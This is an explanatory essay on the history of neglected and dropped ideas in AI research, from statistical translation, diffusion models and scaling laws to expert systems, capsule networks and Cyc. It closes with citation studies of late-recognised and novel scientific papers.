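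By 2005 statistical translation had won the research contest. NIST (2005), the American standards institute, scored systems from 0 to 1 by how many word sequences their output shared with human translations. From Arabic, Google's statistical system scored 0.5131 and SYSTRAN 0.1079. From Chinese, the scores were 0.3531 and 0.1471. This measure may undervalue a good translation that uses different words, and NIST warned that no single measure captured every aspect of performance, but the gaps are very large. Industry moved more slowly. Eighteen years after the referee's report, Och (2006) noted in *Statistical machine translation live* that most of the best commercial systems still used rules.

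Observers attributed Google's win to scale. MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s’il vous plait* reports researcher Kevin Knight's suggestion that Google might have had an edge because it could use a huge number of computers and draw on the entire internet for translated text. NIST's figures make it doubtful that the extra text gave Google its edge, since its Arabic score was 0.5131 when it could use only a shared collection of data and 0.5137 when it could use anything publicly available.

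Computers and text may not fully explain the takeover either. Kenneth Church, one of the rebels, writes in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the field was receptive in the early 1990s partly because it was in a severe funding slump and wanted results it could rely on. He says the rebels wanted only "a seat at the table", and regrets that they left little room for anyone else. Brown told Way that he had hoped linguists would build on the group's mathematics, and that it was unfortunate that the two camps still worked apart.

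### Diffusion models

Diffusion models met with little of this hostility. For about five years, most people simply had something better to use.

In 2014 researchers introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), GANs were the first models to produce realistic images, but they were hard to train and could end up producing only some of the kinds of image they were trained on. For example, a GAN trained on many kinds of animal might draw only dogs.

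Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, borrowed a different approach from the physics of how substances spread, such as ink in water. It works like this:

1. Take a training image, shrink every pixel value slightly toward zero and add a little random noise.
2. Repeat many times, until only noise is left.
3. Train a neural network to estimate, from a noisy image, what the image looked like one step earlier.
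4. To make a new image, start from pure noise and apply the network over and over.

Each noising step replaces a pixel's value x with √(1 − β) × x + √β × ε, where ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. With β = 0.02, a pixel of 0.5 shrinks to 0.495 and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. In a typical later design, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, after which about 0.6% of the original value remains.

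The steps have to be small so that the reverse of each step also follows a bell curve. The network then only needs to estimate that curve's centre and width. This turns the intractable task of describing every plausible image at once into a long series of ordinary prediction problems.

The first diffusion models produced poor images. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that you had to squint to see a truck in a coloured blob. His models covered the whole range of training images, which GANs often failed to do, but their pictures looked worse than those from GANs and took much too long to make. He doesn't think people found the method exciting at the time. In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a closely related method without knowing about diffusion models. He learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him.

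Ho, Jain and Abbeel wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images. They used a more modern network and trained it to predict the noise in an image instead of the cleaner image. They also simplified the training objective by dropping the weights that the theory gives to the error at each noise level. This made the network concentrate more on very noisy images, which are harder to clean up.

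They measured quality with the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their model scored 3.17, the best comparable GAN 3.26, and Song's 2019 model 25.32. When they kept the theoretical weights in the training objective and changed nothing else, their model scored 13.51. Simplifying the objective therefore moved the model from well behind the best GAN to slightly ahead of it.

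So neither a lack of data nor a lack of scale seems to have been the main obstacle. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had also trained on CIFAR-10 in 2015, and Ho and colleagues deliberately kept the number of steps in line with earlier work. Faster chips probably made the experiments easier, but somebody could have tried the new objective years earlier. The choice of measure also mattered, because the 2020 model still scored worse than several rivals on an older one, the probability a model gives to real images. Jonathan Ho told Quanta Magazine that he knew he needed great-looking pictures to get the community's attention.

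A year later, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported that the method had won on a harder test, with an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet pictures 128 pixels wide. The model matched a leading GAN with as few as 25 passes through the network per image, while covering more of the variety in the data. Other researchers then learned to steer diffusion with text, and by 2022 companies were using the method in image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

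### The scaling hypothesis

According to the scaling hypothesis, neural networks keep getting better, and gain new abilities, as developers give them more weights, data and computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil held an early version, in which they expected good algorithms to appear once computers matched the power of the brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made dated predictions based on the idea.

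In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for supporting the scaling hypothesis early, recalls finding it ludicrous at first, as an outsider in the mid-2000s. Algorithms seemed to require deep insight, and the idea that a big enough computer would produce them sounded like magical thinking. Branwen now thinks researchers' papers encouraged this mistake by presenting discoveries as products of insight and leaving out the trial and error. Even a scientist who had succeeded by trying many things could easily suppose that other labs had succeeded through insight. In 2017 a group at Baidu published evidence that error falls predictably with scale, but Branwen recalls that it got little attention because it had no immediate use.

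In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the claim a precise form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss L is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan's group found that when data and training time are not the limit, loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as follows:

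L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula predicts a loss of 2.30 for OpenAI's GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion weights, and 1.60 for GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and had 175 billion. A model with a loss of L typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L, so the formula predicts that this probability rises from about 10% to about 20% when the model is 117 times as large.

People understandably thought this crude, since doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by only about 5% and the formula can't be used to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. The hypothesis was interesting because its supporters also bet that small, steady gains in prediction would add up to useful skills. GPT-3 was a good test of that bet. It could often do a new task when given a few examples in its instructions, with no further training, and the larger versions did this much better than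 the smaller ones. Branwen remembers that many people on Twitter nevertheless dismissed it because it did not hold the record on standard benchmarks.

Branwen gave this account in 2024, after he had been vindicated, so it may exaggerate how few people agreed with him. But he also admits that he was wrong at first, which makes the account more useful than most such stories. The early formula also needed correction. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for their data. Their 70-billion-weight model, trained on about four times as much text, beat a 280-billion-weight model that had used the same amount of computation. Their formula also includes a minimum loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable.

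### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out for decades before succeeding thanks to chips designed for video games. She suggests that capsule networks, an alternative design that Hinton helped to develop, may be losing out because today's chips handle their operations badly. She worries that the problem is getting worse, because companies now build chips specifically for the dominant kind of neural network, which makes anything different harder to try.

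The argument is plausible for neural networks and for Weaver, but it is hard to test. Supporters of any failed idea can say that it lost the lottery, and only success on new hardware would prove them right. Hardware is also not entirely a matter of luck, since Google designed its own chips for neural networks after those networks had begun to work. Diffusion models ran on the same chips as GANs, so Hooker's argument does little to explain their delay. It is more useful for examining a particular idea, by asking which operation is too slow and how much it would cost to run a small version anyway. If the idea's supporters cannot answer, hardware is probably not the main obstacle.

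Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered a bolder explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that make use of growing computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers keep building in knowledge because it helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls and a simpler method using more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Translation also fits the pattern well. Church suggested in 2011 that the field might soon swing back toward linguistic theory, but it adopted neural networks, which rely even less on linguists' rules.

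The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful networks contain a lot of human design. Image networks such as LeCun's are designed to treat an object as the same object when it moves across the picture, and people choose and label the training data. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving as they once had, and that relying on computation takes a lot of money and energy. Sutton could answer that a little structure is compatible with the lesson as long as the method keeps improving with scale, but then the lesson gives less guidance, because researchers must still decide which structure to keep.

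"The Bitter Lesson" also doesn't help researchers predict when a method will succeed. A researcher who had followed its advice in 1949 and worked on statistical translation would have waited about forty years for adequate machines. Nor does it help them choose among methods that all use computation. GANs and diffusion models both learn from data on large computers, and the difference between them in 2020 came partly from a clever choice of training objective, the sort of human insight that Sutton tells people not to count on.

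### Are language models a dead end?

The scaling hypothesis is now the dominant view in industry, but some of the people who were right about earlier neglected ideas criticize it. LeCun thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He argues that they learn mainly from text and lack a "world model" that would let them predict the consequences of actions and plan. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features of what happens next. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current approach as the central part of an AI system. He left Meta later that year to start a company based on his alternative.

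One of his arguments is mathematical. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and n is 200, that is about 13%, and for long answers it is practically zero. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model can't recover from these errors. A model that can notice a mistake and go back does not follow this formula.

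Sutton raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models imitate what people have written and have no goals in the world against which to check whether they are right. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, and he expects such agents to overtake language models, which depend on a stock of human knowledge. In his view, the bitter lesson will then count against language models, although many people treat them as its best example.

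By late 2026, systems built on language models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and computers had checked many of the proofs. This is strong evidence against the argument from accumulating errors, which implies that language models should fail at long proofs. In 2022 LeCun had also said that no future GPT trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models got this right within about a year.

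The record is weaker evidence against the critics' broader claims. LeCun's deadline has not yet passed. Also, computers can check proofs and programs, and developers use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning. Sutton could fairly call this a step toward his own view, while supporters of scaling could just as fairly say that language models incorporated the improvement and kept advancing. There is no agreed test of general intelligence to settle which description is right.

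Both camps can claim to be the neglected one because they measure neglect differently. The critics look at money and jobs, most of which go to work on language models. Understanding AI takes their concern seriously and warns that the lesson of AlexNet could become dogma, and that the field would then need a new generation of stubborn dissenters. Supporters of scaling look at opinion. They remember how GPT-3 was received, and can point to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. An idea can have most of a field's money and still be a minority view among its researchers. Showing that either idea gets too little effort would require estimating how much each is worth, which is what LeCun, Sutton and their opponents disagree about.

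## Fashionable methods that were dropped, and neglected ones that stayed unproductive

Neural networks, statistical translation and diffusion models all eventually worked. Other ideas had devoted supporters, large budgets or famous backers, and still lost their place or never delivered. An idea can fail because tests refute its supporters' claims, because a rival overtakes it even though it works, or because people absorb it, using it under another name or as part of something larger. Only refutation gives researchers a strong reason to stop for good. Support vector machines, for example, overtook neural networks in the 1990s, but neural networks later came back. The failures that historians record are famous ones, as are the successes, so neither can supply a base rate.

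### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules collected from a human specialist. In a system for assembling computer orders, one rule might add a second cabinet to any order with more than four disk drives, and another a power supply for every cabinet. A separate program, the inference engine, can start from the order and apply every rule whose conditions hold. It can also start from a possible conclusion and look for facts that support it. Knowledge engineers wrote the rules by interviewing experts, running test cases and tracing each mistake back to the rule that caused it.

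Expert systems appealed to companies as a way to copy scarce expertise. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the standard example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

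Buyers then discovered the weaknesses that Senator lists. Expert systems gave unreliable answers near the edge of what their rules covered, could not learn, handled uncertain information badly and cost a lot to keep up to date. Upkeep was expensive partly because a new rule can change the effect of old ones. XCON's first 480 rules made about 115,000 pairs that might interact, and 5,000 rules would make about 12.5 million. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million. That was a good bargain for DEC, but few other companies could sustain such an effort.

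In 1995 Grandon Gill published a telephone survey of expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Companies had stopped using most of them by 1992, while about a third were thriving. Gill concluded that many of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic goals but were dropped because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed. The method may still be partly at fault, because a system that decays when a few specialists leave has a technical weakness as well as a managerial one.

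The rules themselves stayed in use. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, and in the 1990s programmers called the same basic idea "business logic", as Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts. The old name had become a liability. Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, notes that companies of the 1990s would accept tools from AI only without the label, and Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the AI firms of the 1980s *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Senator found that between 1989 and 1996 expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main American AI conference, though they still appeared at its sister conference for working applications. Counting only research papers would therefore have missed that the idea was still in use.

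### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The American boom was funded partly out of fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to create a new kind of computer, run by an institute called ICOT. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes the core function of future computing as "logical inference using knowledgebases". The project chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. Given a list of parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can answer questions about grandparents without further instructions. ICOT built special parallel machines to make many such inferences at once.

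Japan's Fifth Generation computer project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a June 1992 New York Times story, which reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software away to anyone who wanted it. According to the story, the project's technical path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since taken a different one.

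Evan Tick, an American who had worked at ICOT, described one likely criticism in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992), that the project had naively tried to surpass ordinary microprocessors, which got faster every year. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a special machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in under seven years unless it improves too. In the same way, general-purpose workstations beat the special computers that American firms had built for expert systems. Tick thought the project's less noticed success was training a generation of computer scientists and bringing them into contact with one another. That is a real benefit, but one could say the same of almost any well-funded research project.

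### Support vector machines

The support vector machine came from Bell Labs, the same laboratory that produced LeCun's cheque-reading networks. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls working there with LeCun, Bengio and the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, and dates the invention to 1991, when Bernhard Boser decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms.

The algorithm finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the two classes. Each example is a list of numbers x, and the algorithm chooses a number b and a list of weights w of the same length as x. The dot product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. The algorithm scales w and b so that w·x + b is exactly +1 for the nearest examples on one side and −1 for the nearest on the other. An example's distance from the boundary is |w·x + b| divided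 by the length of w, so the margin is 2 divided by the length of w. To make the margin as wide as possible, the algorithm finds the shortest w for which w·x + b is at least +1 for every example in one class and at most −1 for every example in the other. If the nearest examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then w is (½, ½), b is 0 and the margin is about 2.83, the full distance between them. Only the nearest examples, called "support vectors", affect the boundary.

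The algorithm uses the examples only through dot products of pairs, so a kernel can take the place of those dot products. One such kernel replaces x·z, the dot product of two examples, with (1 + x·z)². If each example has two numbers, multiplying this out gives the dot product of two lists of six numbers, including the product x₁x₂ that solves XOR. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, (1 + x·z)⁴ gives the dot product over about 16 billion features with fewer than 800 multiplications.

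Theorists had shown that kernel methods, then the most popular, could learn any function given enough examples. In a December talk, LeCun (2007) answered that this did not show they could do so efficiently. Bengio, in *On the Challenge of Learning Abstractions*, used circuit theory to make a similar case against them. Parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert had used against perceptrons, shows the difficulty. A circuit with many layers can compute the parity of 20 inputs by chaining 19 XORs. A support vector machine with the most common kernel, which compares examples by distance, needs at least 524,288 support vectors for the same task, and that minimum doubles with each added input.

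Parity is an extreme case, so the argument could not prove that kernels would fail on photographs. In course slides, LeCun listed support vector machines among the methods that "won't take us there", but labelled the list speculation. AlexNet beat support vector machines in 2012, which supported his view. They remain a sensible choice for small datasets, but neural networks overtook them on large ones.

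### Layer-by-layer pretraining

The same critics were less successful in choosing a remedy. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, noted that deep networks often got stuck in poor solutions when training began from random weights. As a remedy, they pointed to a procedure Hinton and colleagues had introduced in 2006, which first trains each layer separately on unlabelled data.

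The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler relative of the design that Hinton had once preferred to backpropagation. It has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. Training works like this:

1. Set the visible units to a training example, and switch on each hidden unit with a probability that depends on the weighted total of its inputs.
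2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the visible ones in the same way, then recompute the hidden units from the reconstruction.
3. Raise each weight in proportion to how often its two units are on together for real data, and lower it in proportion to how often they are on together for reconstructions. If the figures are 60% and 40%, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.02.
4. After many examples, fix these weights, treat the hidden units' outputs as data for another machine on top, and repeat.

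Backpropagation then adjusts the whole stack with labelled examples. The method was attractive because labels were scarce and unlabelled data was plentiful, and it persuaded many researchers that deep networks were worth another try.

Researchers soon found simpler solutions. The S-shaped curve in older networks never has a slope above 0.25. If the weights are around 1, a correction that passes back through eight layers shrinks to less than 0.002% of its original size. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio himself used units that output zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise, so an active unit has a slope of 1. With plenty of labelled data, these networks did as well without pretraining as with it. A year earlier Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had trained deep networks by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics chip, and misclassified only 0.35% of MNIST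 digits. AlexNet did not use layer-by-layer pretraining either.

Researchers dropped the procedure but kept the idea of training on unlabelled data first. Language model developers do this on a vast scale, though they train all the layers together.

### Generative adversarial networks

GANs need no formula for what makes an image realistic. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to increase the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones, and adjusts G to reduce the same total. If G produced every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in the real data, D's best estimate would be ½ for every image.

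Ordinary training reduces a single error, but the two networks in a GAN push the same number in opposite directions and may never settle. Suppose one player changes x to lower the product xy while the other changes y to raise it. Both could rest at x = 0 and y = 0. But if they start anywhere else and move at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, each step takes them about 0.5% farther from that point, and after 500 steps they are about twelve times as far away. Researchers found many ways to reduce such problems, and by the late 2010s GANs made the best artificial photographs.

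Diffusion models, which are trained only by ordinary prediction, overtook generative adversarial networks (GANs) in about 2021. Adversarial training is still used as a component. For example, Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and its developers used a discriminator to help train the compressor. Choosing GANs in 2016 is hard to fault, because diffusion models still made poor pictures then.

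### Capsule networks

Hinton introduced capsule networks in 2017, five years after AlexNet. AIwire's *AI's Cool New Thing* (2017) reported a "buzz" about them and the hope that they would radically reduce the data and computing power that deep learning needs. Capsule networks addressed a real weakness in the usual image networks, which recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture but need many more examples to recognise it when it is rotated or stretched.

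A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant. A capsule for a nose multiplies its vector by a learned table of weights to predict the vector of a face. If the predictions from the nose, mouth and eyes agree, there is probably a face.

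Each part's capsule starts by dividing its output equally among the capsules for possible wholes. For each whole, the network computes the dot product of the part's prediction and the whole's current vector, then gives larger shares to the wholes with higher dot products. With two possible wholes, dot products of 1 and 0 change the shares from 50–50 to 73–27. The network repeats this a few times for every image.

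Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, reported that a capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for an ordinary network with more than four times as many weights. On digits distorted in ways that neither type of network had been trained on, a capsule network got 79% right and an ordinary network 66%. But on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as ordinary networks had when researchers first tried them on those photographs. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the photographs' varied backgrounds. They compared capsules to the recurrent networks used in speech research around 2000, which were better in principle but still needed many "small insights".

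Those insights did not arrive. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) put the best capsule system at 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best other system reached about 91%. Hardware may explain the failure. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) found that the easiest way to run capsules on standard software moved about a hundred times more data than necessary.

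But Mitterreiter and colleagues also found problems in small networks on small images, where slow hardware matters much less. They trained 121 designs and checked whether parts connected to different wholes in different pictures, as the theory required. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, the connections in the middle layers hardly changed between images. Fewer than half of the capsules in the third and fourth layers were still active, because corrections faded before reaching those layers. This network classified 99.2% of its digits correctly without forming the hierarchy of parts and wholes it was designed to form. Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which removing the routing made a capsule network better at handling distorted images, which was supposed to be its strength.

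Researchers have therefore come close to refuting the 2017 design, and Hooker's suggestion that capsules lost a hardware lottery looks weaker. The broader idea of representing parts and wholes remains open. Hinton proposed another way to represent them in 2021, but nobody had built it when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote.

### Cyc and hand-built knowledge

AI researchers of the 1970s had good reason to think that understanding language required knowledge. Parsing both "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" correctly requires knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished in 1971, avoided most of the problem by limiting its world to coloured blocks on a simulated table. It answered complicated questions about them, using a hand-written subroutine for each verb, and textbooks reprinted its conversation for decades. Winograd later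 said that he had carefully scripted the conversation and that the program was never reliable, even in its small world. Other researchers kept writing linguistic knowledge by hand until statistical methods displaced their systems. They were probably right that language requires knowledge, but people didn't have to enter it themselves.

Douglas Lenat thought earlier programs had failed because they knew too little. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes Cyc's basic idea as encoding knowledge in statements of logic and combining them to derive conclusions. One general statement can replace many specific ones. For example, 10,000 groups of animals form about 50 million pairs. Stating once that two groups share no members unless one contains the other removes the need to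 enter "no mouse is a moose" and all the similar statements.

Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the first eleven years took a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-written statements. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual total at 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and says that the breakthroughs Lenat kept predicting never came. Communications of the ACM gives a cost of more than $500 million, so the figure is uncertain. Liu is a committed supporter of scaling and therefore unsympathetic to Cyc's approach, but also points out that Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was so secretive that outsiders have no evidence of general intelligence to examine.

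Cyc did find customers, including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, which also quotes a former colleague who thinks most people have used techniques that began with Cyc. But in 2016, when a new company was trying to sell it widely, Cyc still needed new knowledge added to find patients for the clinic's studies, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as logic. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat argued for combining the two approaches.

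*Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary by Erdem (2023), quotes Lenat as saying that few people get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", and that they should take it. At those odds Cyc was likely to fail, so its failure doesn't show that starting it was a mistake. Continuing for four decades is harder to defend. If Cyc had a 5% chance of being a sound project at first, and a sound project had a 70% chance of a clear breakthrough in each decade, then the chance that Cyc was sound would fall to about 1.6% after ten years without a breakthrough, and to about 0.5% after twenty.

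### What contemporaries could tell

Some people saw the problems with expert systems at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984. Roger Schank of Yale doubted expert systems because nobody yet knew how to put everything an expert knows into a computer. He expected large companies to staff their AI groups with people with little training, then turn against AI when the groups disappointed them. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State said researchers had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it, and he rejected the idea that running 30,000 rules would make up for this.

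John McDermott, the designer of XCON, replied that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Someone in the audience then asked him to name successful systems other than XCON. He named several, but did not know how much money most of them saved or how widely people used them. A method with one famous success and several others of unclear value may owe that success to an unusually suitable problem.

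The sceptics were better at diagnosing problems than at forecasting what would follow. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the panel, described an "AI Winter" in which start-ups fail and funding disappears. He thought it unlikely, but much the same happened a few years later. Chandrasekaran expected only an "AI dusk".

Schank's objection in the 1980s, that nobody knew how to capture a whole expert, also resembles the one that had driven people away from neural networks in the 1960s, that nobody knew how to train hidden layers. Both objections were accurate, but researchers later solved only the hidden-layer problem. Supporters' arguments were just as hard to tell apart, since Hinton defended capsules by comparing them to recurrent networks, which had needed only more work. The poor result on CIFAR-10 might have warned people about capsules in 2017, but the first diffusion models had done badly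 on the same photographs two years earlier.

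## What citation and publication data show about neglected ideas

Citation databases cover millions of papers, most of which no historian would write about, but they record only attention. According to a history cited by Work, publications on neural networks increased tenfold between 1980 and 1990. Backpropagation strengthened the case for neural networks in those years, but the count alone could not have shown whether the newcomers were right to join.

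### Papers that found readers late

Most papers' citations peak within a few years of publication and then decline. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that researchers mostly ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. To identify one, earlier studies had to choose how many years a paper must go mostly uncited and how many citations it must then receive. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided these choices by scoring every paper with a "beauty coefficient", B. They applied it to 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences.

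To calculate B, plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from its year of publication to its best year. For each year t up to that peak, subtract the actual citations cₜ from the height of the line ℓₜ, and divide by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. Then add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Suppose a paper gets no citations until its twentieth year, when it gets 40. The line rises by two citations a year, so the gaps are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, and B is 380. A second paper with the same peak but five citations in every earlier year would score 66.5. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score zero.

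Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". Long delays still seem rare in their data. A score of 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%, and a score of 318 put it in the top thousand, about one paper in 22,000. But chance does not explain the long delays. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while in the real data, one paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

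Late citations usually came from other fields. For about 80% of the top thousand papers, at least three quarters of all citations were from other disciplines. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the much less likely it is to find an audience. The length of the wait mattered less for papers that had been cited a little all along.

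There is less evidence about machine learning. Van Raan grouped computer science with engineering, and Ke and colleagues used a database of journals, while machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Still, the high-scoring papers include some on the field's standard tools. One is on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from complicated probability distributions. Another is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers. Citations of Pearson's paper began to rise sharply in 2002.

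### Why late citation is not vindication

Citation counts can understate how widely an idea is used, as they did with Pearson's paper. Statisticians had used principal component analysis for decades before 2002, but they often learned it from later authors and cited them instead. Similarly, companies went on using rule-based programs after researchers had stopped putting "expert systems" in the titles of their papers.

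Other papers near the top of the list drew little attention until researchers had a use for them. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphitic oxide in 1958, and citations rose sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The recipe then became a convenient first step in making graphene-like materials. The delay is a good example of a missing complement, but there is no sign that chemists scorned the recipe in the meantime.

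Researchers may also cite a paper without agreeing with it, so a revival isn't necessarily evidence that the paper's main claim was right. In a 1935 paper, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 1994. Physicists value it for drawing attention to entanglement, but later experiments ruled out the kind of local theory that Einstein hoped would complete quantum mechanics. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a split in a small group became popular some thirty years later because network scientists wanted to test their algorithms on its data.

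### How novel papers fare

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured a paper's novelty by the journals it cites, which anyone can see on the day of publication. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave a new pair more weight if the two journals rarely appeared alongside the same other journals. In 2001, for example, Peter Klein and colleagues linked an epilepsy drug to a mechanism that controls genes. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. That put it in the most novel 1% of its field.

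Of 661,643 research articles published in 2001, 89% made no new pair. Wang and colleagues followed the citations for 15 years and adjusted for field, number of authors and number of references. A paper's odds of becoming one of the most cited 1% in its field were 57% higher if it was in the most novel 1% than if it made no new pairs. The most novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth rather than in the middle.

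The 57% increase in odds is less impressive in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a big hit, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance.

Highly novel papers also succeeded late, and their success came from other fields. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, these papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Even after 15 years, highly novel papers were no more likely than others to be among the most cited in their own fields, but their odds of being among the most cited in other fields were 95% higher. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure based on citations in the first two years. A committee that judged researchers by two years of citations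 would therefore tend to penalise work that is more likely to be highly cited in the long run.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. This rule excludes some of the combinations that were never taken up, which matters for studying neglect, but they got similar results without it. A more basic limitation is that unusual references are only a rough sign of an unusual idea. The first diffusion models, which borrowed from thermodynamics, would probably have scored as novel, while AlexNet probably would not, since it was similar to a network from 1998.

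### When a star scientist dies

A respected scientist may keep other people's ideas out of a field, but it is hard to know what would have happened without that scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses early deaths as a natural experiment. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It compares 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

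After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. They published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1%, but no more that ended up in the least cited quarter. Most of them had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

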